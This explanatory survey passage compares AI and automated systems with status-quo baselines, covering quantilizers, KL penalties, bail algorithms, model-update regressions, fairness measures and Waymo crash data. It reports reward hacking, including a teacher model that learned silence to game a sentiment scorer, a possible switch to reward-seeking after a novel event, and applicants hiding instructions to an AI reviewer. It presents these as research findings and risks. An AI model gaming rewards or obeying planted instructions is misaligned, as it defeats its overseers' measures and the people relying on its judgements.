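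The limit on harm follows in two steps. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Dropping all but the best fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

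expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

Nobody has to know what c is, because the limit holds for every kind of harm at once, including kinds the designers never considered. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit achieves the goal better, because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

| Chance of harm under the trusted distribution | Most it can be with q = 0.5 | Most it can be with q = 0.01 |
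|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 | No limit |

This guarantee is useful against a one-in-a-million disaster but almost worthless for group B in the invented hospital, where one patient in five already suffers a serious error. A quantilizer that learned from the hospital's past decisions could make twice as many such errors with q = 0.5, and with q = 0.01 the guarantee would allow any error rate. Even if the harm is unrelated to how the agent ranks actions, it continues at about its old rate.

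Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. If an agent picks from the top 1% twice, a particular pair of actions can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. The chance of a disaster that requires both actions could then rise from one in a million to one in 100. The 100-fold limit still applies to harms that add up from one decision to the next, but not to harms that depend on a combination of actions.

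Unmeasured benefits can also weaken a quantilizer's safety guarantee. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions each do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half each do 100 units of unmeasured damage. The average is zero, so the distribution looks safe, but a quantilizer might select mostly damaging actions. Carey shows that the guarantee is useful only when there is a limit on how much unmeasured good an action can do. Without that limit, simply imitating people has the better guarantee.

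Carey also tested quantilizers on altered versions of three computer games, using 380 to 3,835 recorded human attempts per game. The agents pursued a flawed score. In one game, the true goal was for a simulated figure to hop forwards, but the flawed score rewarded leaning forwards. Agents that maximised the flawed score did badly on the true one in all three games, and quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

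*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting how hard an agent optimises will reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

Best-of-N sampling, a close relative of the quantilizer, is widely used, however. It generates N answers from a language model and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so N corresponds to 1/q. The risk again depends on the original model. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies unsafe answers that pass an automated safety check, and attributes the danger to how often the original model writes them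 and how highly the scoring program rates them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers whose ratings are uncertain, without adjusting the distance from the original model.

### Staying near a base model

Developers usually build a chatbot from a base model that has learned to predict human text, and then train it further to earn a reward. To stop it from drifting into strange behaviour that scores well, they often subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate the divergence, they divide the new model's probability of producing each output by the base model's, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average the results over the new model's outputs. If the new model always gives an answer that the base model gave once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, called nats.

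With this penalty, the best possible new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model) × exp(reward/β),

where β is again the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes it as preserving the base model while tilting it towards reward. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their old odds. If the base model writes three answers with a stereotype for every one without, and the reward is the same for both kinds, the ideal trained model keeps the ratio of three to one.

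A limit on KL divergence is also looser than the quantilizer's limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and can raise a one-in-a-million risk to no more than one in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise that risk to about 38%, because the limit applies only to an average across outcomes and the policy could concentrate its divergence on one of them. An outcome is certain to remain impossible only if the base model gives it zero probability.

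*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains how a trained agent can stay close to a base model that closely imitates trustworthy people and still act nothing like them. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't be certain what those people would do, so it gives a small probability to things they would never do. Further training can then amplify that probability.

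The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that favours simple explanations. Until some unprecedented event occurs, the rule "behave like the trusted people until that event, then do whatever earns the most reward" fits the past exactly as well as the plain rule "behave like the trusted people". If the event is simple to describe, the longer rule is only slightly more complicated, so the predictor must give it significant probability, and an agent can switch to it with only a small divergence from the predictor. More training data rules out only the events that have already happened, and there are always others that have not.

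Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of this in a real model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in conversation with a student, played by the unmodified model, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation has gone silent, more silence is easy to predict. With 10 nats, the teacher learned a partial version of the same strategy. An automated judge preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

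The experiment tested only part of the theory, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. The theory attributes a behaviour's simplicity to its high reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. The practical warning still holds. Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, so a low average divergence per word can hide a complete change of behaviour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly plots true reward against divergence to find the point where more selection starts to do harm.

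As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that considers every plausible model of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. If one of those models is correct, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people themselves. The probabilities may add up to less than one, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Even a perfect one would exclude only what trusted people never do, so the agent could still repeat their regular mistakes.

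### When the default does harm

How much a default deserves protection depends on how it came about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the present usually contains the results of long human effort, so an agent that disregards human preferences is likely to destroy much that is valuable. They measure the damage on a scale from the value of the future with no agent, 7.8 in their worked example, down to the value of a future unrelated to what people want, which is zero. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the state people have already reached, and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent that froze everything in place would therefore lose almost half the value at stake, even though it left nothing worse than it was at the start.

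Marklund and colleagues call cases where human activity makes things worse contrived. That is reasonable for their example, which has one designer with one set of preferences, but less so for a society in which some people have worked to create arrangements that harm others, as with colonial slavery.

A distance penalty can protect such arrangements without anyone intending it. In the invented hospital, system Y would reduce serious errors by 20 a year overall, with 24 fewer in group B and four more in group A. If the penalty counts every change in either group, it treats helping group B as a side effect. Y is then 28 errors away from today, and the hospital keeps its present software once the weight on distance exceeds 20/28, or about 0.71. If the penalty counts only the four extra errors, the hospital adopts Y as long as the weight is below five.

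Designers who know which harms they want to reduce can penalise them directly. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for finishing its task and penalises specific bad steps, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, the method brought violations close to zero, and the agent still had a high success rate and took roughly as many actions as before. On a benchmark that a small model rarely solved, it cut harmful actions to about a sixth. Because the penalty doesn't refer to a default, it applies equally to bad steps that people take every day. It doesn't address harms that nobody has listed. Keeping the agent close to ordinary behaviour is still useful for those, as long as ordinary behaviour almost never causes them.

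## Experiments on replacing one model or decision-maker with another

Researchers have tested how much software could improve on ordinary human decisions and on those of older software. The average result often improves, but some people or cases usually do worse.

### Judges and an algorithm for bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict that risk, using records of New York City judges' decisions from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The researchers then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted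 risk.

Judges jailed about 26% of defendants. The algorithm would have cut failures to appear by 24.7% if it had jailed the same number but chosen them by predicted risk. It could instead have jailed 41.9% fewer people with no change in failures to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime they checked, including violent crime.

The table shows the racial breakdown when the number of people in jail stays the same.

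| Release rule | Fall in failures to appear | Black share of those jailed | Black and Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm without a racial constraint | 24.7% | 59.8% | 90.1% |
| Algorithm held to the judges' racial shares | 24.6% | 57.3% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm with equal release rates for all races | 23.0% | 48.8% | 82.0% |

Without a constraint, the algorithm would have made the jail population slightly more Black than the judges did. Preventing that would add almost no failures to appear. Requiring equal release rates would add slightly more and would keep about 2,250 Black defendants out of jail for every 100,000 cases, but the same number of other defendants would be jailed instead.

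Some defendants are worse off under every version of the algorithm that jails as many people as the judges did. Per 100,000 defendants, the unconstrained algorithm prevents about 2,800 failures to appear. Jailing one person prevents at most one of these failures, so the algorithm must jail at least that many people whom the judges released. Many of them would have returned to court, since even among the riskiest 1% of defendants, 44% of those whom judges released did.

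These figures are partly guesses, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The simulation assumes they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have jailed someone for a reason the records omit, such as a threat made in court. To reduce this problem, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges who had been assigned similar cases. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it matched the jailing rate of stricter judges. The algorithm prevented more failures than those judges did. This is good evidence that the algorithm can choose which additional defendants to jail, but weaker evidence that it can choose whom to release among people whom even lenient judges jailed, and the 41.9% figure depends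 on such releases.

Later work supports the finding that judges make avoidable mistakes. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 New York City decisions and found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation. This means, roughly, that no consistent way of weighing jail against misconduct could explain their choices if they judged the risks accurately. But other economists, after correcting for the missing outcomes, estimated that a sophisticated algorithm would discriminate against Black defendants in the city, even without race in its data.

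The choice of human baseline matters too. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm. The result was nearly the same under similar conditions, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people were not told immediately whether each prediction was right, which is closer to a judge's situation.

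Courts also tend to give judges a risk score instead of replacing them. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider such scores raised release rates only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. A simulation of full replacement would miss the effect seen in an experiment with invented defendants, which *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* recounts. Adding a risk score lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones.

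### Right before, wrong after

When one model replaces another, an evaluator can more easily see who loses by running both on the same cases. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. For example, an update could raise accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 cases and still have a negative flip rate of 3%, meaning that the new model gets 30 cases wrong that the old one got right.

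| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The gain of 20 cases consists of 50 corrections minus 30 new errors, or negative flips. From the two accuracy figures alone, the number of negative flips could have been anywhere from 0 to 80. The same missing information limits estimates of the harm rate in medicine, but here a second test can supply it.

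*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which is 30 out of 80 (37.5%) in this example. Some researchers instead divide the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 30 out of 900 (3.3%). Published rates are therefore not always comparable.

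Even retraining the same design can cause many flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their outputs differed on 10.4% of the images. If each classifier alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no improvement in accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips are most likely when an update adds new categories.

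Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the cases the old one got right. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 15 times as many parameters.

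*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that caps the negative flip rate during training, sometimes at zero. If each case is a person, a cap of zero means that nobody may end up worse off. But Yan and colleagues point out that a copy of the old model also has a rate of zero. Since such a copy keeps every old mistake, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

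### A better assistant and a worse team

A new error can do more damage than an old one, because people may have learned to work around the old one. An update that corrects 50 errors and introduces 30 could therefore do more harm than good. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned that a program is reliable for elderly patients. An update makes the program more accurate overall but less accurate for elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for them.

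One test of the idea was a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. For each object, a worker could accept an AI's recommendation or pay for a perfect answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and buying the perfect answer earned nothing after its cost. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

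Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. The teams did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but worse than they would have with the old AI if it introduced some.

The payments show how this can happen. A worker who knew exactly when to trust the old AI would earn $3.20 per 100 objects. If the new AI's 15 errors all fall on objects where the worker has learned to trust the AI, and the worker doesn't notice, they accept 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones and earn 20 cents. The loss is temporary, because they can earn $3.40 once they have learned the new pattern. In a hospital, though, patients would bear the loss while the doctor learned.

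The game exaggerates the problem in one respect. Bansal and colleagues assigned the correct answers at random, so workers could not spot an error by looking at the object, whereas a doctor can examine the patient. They also used real data to compare classifiers trained on 200 examples with replacements trained on 5,000. One replacement for predicting hospital deaths was correct on only 40% of the cases its predecessor had got right, although it was better overall at ranking patients by risk. Few real updates involve such a large increase in training data. Penalizing new errors during training preserved more of the old correct answers, at first with little loss of performance.

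### Upgrading a language model

The count is harder for language models because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the model labels to simulate no real change, questions almost never met both criteria.

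| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
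| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every upgrade, the new model did reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. The losses can also be concentrated in one subject. On the 57 medical questions, GPT-5.5 scored 3.2 points lower than GPT-5.4, although it did better on specialist knowledge as a whole. However, 57 questions is a small sample, and GPT-5.6 Sol more than made up the loss. Such losses would probably be less common in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve or decline.

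A company that tries each question only once on each model will miss many losses. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable losses, counting each question once per upgrade and including the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing one answer from each model showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of them. The size of a loss also depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.9-point fall in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Such differences hardly affect a person reading the answer, but they can break a program that expects an exact layout.

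The same model upgrade can improve or worsen results depending on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used language models to grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. With a simple prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset. With a prompt that broke the task into separate questions, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

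Across two datasets, 28.0% of judgements made with the simple prompt went from correct to incorrect in that upgrade. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all cases. If so, the newer model got wrong nearly half of the cases that the older model had got right. In the later upgrade from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the figure was only 2.3%, so not every upgrade causes so many new errors.

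A company could keep the old model for cases where the new one is likely to fail, if it could identify them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of such failures in upgrades of small open-weight models. On multiple-choice tests, new errors were concentrated on questions where the old model had been unsure, but in programming this pattern was weak or absent. They also sent the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. In the clearest success, accuracy on 164 programming problems rose by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In other cases, the old model fixed some new errors but undid about as many improvements.

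Keeping the old model may not be possible, because suppliers retire models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had to change models. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the application had failed without any warning to users. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. These developers could no longer keep the status quo, so the useful comparison was between possible replacements.

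### When the old decisions are the measure of error

All these tests need a correct answer to compare with. If that answer is itself a past human decision, a model can score perfectly by repeating an injustice. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call a fairness measure bias-preserving if a model that perfectly reproduces the decisions in its data always passes it. Such a measure takes existing disparities as the neutral starting point, unlike the measures they call bias-transforming.

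Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally able to repay a loan, and a bank's staff approved 60 of the men and 30 of the women. A model that copies these decisions makes no errors for either sex when measured against them. It therefore passes equalised odds, a bias-preserving measure that requires equal error rates. It fails demographic parity, a bias-transforming measure that requires equal approval rates, because its approval rate is 30 percentage points higher for men.

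Wachter and colleagues argue that European non-discrimination law aims to reduce inequality in practice, so developers should not treat the status quo as neutral by default. They favour a measure that compares groups' approval rates after adjusting for legitimate factors, such as income. Somebody has to decide which factors are legitimate, and income may itself reflect past discrimination.

Equal rates are not always the right aim either. If 20% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, a perfect test flags twice the share of people in the first group. Forcing the rates to match would mean missing sick people or alarming healthy ones. A bias-preserving measure is reasonable here because whether someone has the disease is a medical fact. The bail algorithm is a less clear case. It predicted whether people would return to court, which is a fact and not a judge's opinion, but poverty or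 a lack of transport can make returning harder.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues studied how decisions affect a group afterward. Their lending model assumes that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

For example, a disadvantaged group might have 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

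| Share of the group approved | Average change in credit score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 80% | +1.5 |
| 100% | −6 |

If the bank now approves 20% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of another, raising the disadvantaged group's rate to 50% helps it. If the other group's rate is 80%, matching that rate leaves the disadvantaged group worse off than under the bank's present policy, although still better off than with no loans. Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal approval rates, known as demographic parity, can help or harm a group in this way, as can requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay. Their model measures benefit and harm only through credit scores, so it leaves out other things a borrower might gain from a loan, such as a car to get to work.

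### Equality by making some people worse off

A developer can also satisfy a fairness measure by levelling down. Suppose a cancer test misses 10% of tumours in one group and 20% in another. If the developer ignored some correct alarms in the first group, both rates would be 20%, but ten more of every 100 patients with cancer in that group would go undiagnosed.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers narrowed the gaps between groups by lowering performance for all of them, with the largest losses in the groups that had done best. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell trace this problem to measuring fairness only by the gap between groups. They instead propose minimum standards for every group, such as detecting at least 85% of tumours. If a test falls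 below the standard for one group, the developer has to improve it for that group, perhaps by accepting more false alarms there or collecting better data.

Berk Ustun, Yang Liu and David Parkes use a baseline-relative criterion to rule out levelling down in *Fairness without Harm* (2019). They train separate models for different groups and require that each group does at least as well with its own model as with one that ignores group membership. They also require that no group would do better with another group's model.

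This works well for diagnosis, because a test can be made more accurate for one group without getting worse for another. It works less well when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a college with 100 places has unfairly given 80 of them to one group, it can't admit more people from the other group without admitting fewer from the first. A rule that no group may lose would protect that unfair advantage, as it would have protected Martin's council contracts.

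### Comparing without correct answers

The MARIA method does not require known correct answers. Chen and colleagues compare the old and new systems on predictability, capability and what they call interaction dominance. Predictability includes whether a system gives the same answer when someone rewords the input. Capability covers speed, agreement with human reviewers and accuracy on standard tests, where these exist. Interaction dominance is measured through games between the systems, such as trying to persuade each other. The games are the measure least closely linked to risk, since a system that wins arguments may just be better at defending wrong answers.

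Chen and colleagues tried the first two on an organisation that used pairs of people to score applications and was considering replacing one person in each pair with an AI. They ran each application through the AI ten times and changed the wording and order of the text. The scores were stable, but the AI was slightly more sensitive to these changes than people were. It agreed with human reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with each other. Its scores also showed signs of a mild shift in favour of large vendors. Chen and colleagues give no figures for these findings, so readers cannot judge how large the differences were.

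The case study assumes that the human process has tolerable risk and that the AI adds no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. The second assumption needs checking because the trial identified a new risk. An applicant could hide instructions to the AI in a document, which would not work on a human reviewer.

When the correct answers are unknown, lower agreement with human reviewers could mean that the AI makes more mistakes or that it avoids mistakes the reviewers share. Suppose the AI and the present process each accept or reject 100 applications and disagree on 20. The AI could be up to 20 percentage points more or less accurate. Experts could find the exact difference by checking only those 20. If the AI was right on 12 and the present process on eight, the AI is four points more accurate.

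The other 80 cases don't affect that comparison, but they greatly affect absolute risk. If both systems were wrong on all of them, the AI would be 12% accurate and still more accurate than the old process. Chen and colleagues suggest saving scarce expert checks for critical or high-risk cases where people and the AI disagree. Also checking a random sample of the cases where they agree would show how many of the old process's errors the new system repeats.

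## Automated vehicles compared with human drivers

A crash is easier to recognise as an error than a bad score on an application, so driverless cars allow a more direct test of the criterion. One company's cars have now driven far enough without a human driver to give meaningful results.

### From railways to roads

The principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "globally at least as good", comes from French railways. "Globally" refers to overall risk, so engineers can trade one risk for another. A new metro could have slightly more dangerous doors than the old one if better brakes made up for them. In 2021 a French decree applied a similar rule to automated road transport, counting passengers, staff and other people together. Such a rule has the same weakness as a cap on the hospital's total errors.

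In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that authorities should license automated systems only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. Under this standard, matching human drivers is not enough. The commission also held that the people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Although it accepted general programming to reduce the number of injuries, it gave no method for judging a system that injures fewer people in total but more pedestrians.

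Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act uses two baselines: automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety must be better with them than without them. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. It resembles the baseline of fair bidding in Martin's case because it describes how people ought to drive, and other road users are entitled to careful driving even though they often don't get it.

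The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft, lists three standards that the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had proposed:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

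Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. The government chose the first standard. It rejected a stricter one because nobody had defined it and because it might delay vehicles that would prevent injuries.

The draft contains no numerical target. The government expects British trials to be too small for statistically significant crash figures for some time, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Officials will instead look for behaviour such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government assumes, plausibly, that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will improve road safety overall. The Act also requires a yearly review of the fleet's performance, because a vehicle could pass every test and still have a fault that appears once in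 ten million miles. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

A draft United Nations regulation would also require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". In June 2026 the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a competent and careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

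American federal regulators have relied more on crash reports than on a required comparison with human drivers. Companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and in June 2025 the government raised the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one for police reports. But companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines*. Without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate, so the public cannot check whether most American fleets are even as safe as the average driver.

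### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Google's sister company, voluntarily publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Worst result of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
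|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's count, not uncertainty in the human rate. The figure of three may rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

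To build the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) describes the company's work on such an adjustment.

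Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies must report even minor scrapes, so three researchers read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%).

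Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in both analyses, but the size of the reduction differs, most of all in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues also used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gave most weight to the districts where its cars drive. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by Teoh and colleagues'. For all crashes that people would report to the police, including those without injuries, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in the city. A car slightly better than human drivers by one of these benchmarks could easily be worse by the other.

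Counting tows would also overstate the severity of automated vehicles' crashes, because operators often tow a car that is only slightly damaged but cannot resume driving by itself. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal reports from all operators and found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among Waymo's driverless cars through 2024, but the human rate in their data would predict only about one, so there was a one-in-three chance of seeing none even if Waymo's cars were no safer. At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Two instead of six could still be luck, and the expected number may be lower because Waymo's cars do more of their driving on slow streets. Waymo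 says it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths.

The record also covers only one company, Waymo. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other operators or to the cities Waymo enters next. Waymo's totals combine all versions of its software, so a new version could perform worse than the overall average.

### Which human driver?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose drunk drivers cover 1% of all miles and cause 20% of serious crashes. Sober drivers then have a serious crash rate about 19% below the average. An automated car that was 10% safer than the average driver would be more dangerous than a sober driver. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a useful baseline because it reflects how people actually drive, but they say that beating it does not make a deployment "safe".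 Streetsblog USA criticizes the baseline more bluntly in the headline of *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026).

Waymo has tried a stricter baseline in simulation. Its *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. The company reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona and put either this driver or its own software in the car that had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver prevented 62.5% of the collisions and the software prevented 75%, so the software had a third fewer collisions. That is a much smaller advantage than Waymo's cars have over the average driver on real roads. Nobody can repeat the comparison with real crash rates, because no one knows how many miles people drive with perfect attention.

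A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims for modern human-driven cars.

| Human baseline | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 88% | 92% |
| Vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

The newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the whole population. Using these cars as the benchmark barely changes the conclusion about Waymo. It would matter a great deal for a company whose cars were only 10% safer than average, because they would be less safe than an ordinary person driving a recent car.

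The baseline will also move as human driving gets safer. The British government aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 65% from 2022–2024 levels by 2035. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a vehicle that is only as safe as today's average driver will be almost three times as dangerous as the average driver in 2035.

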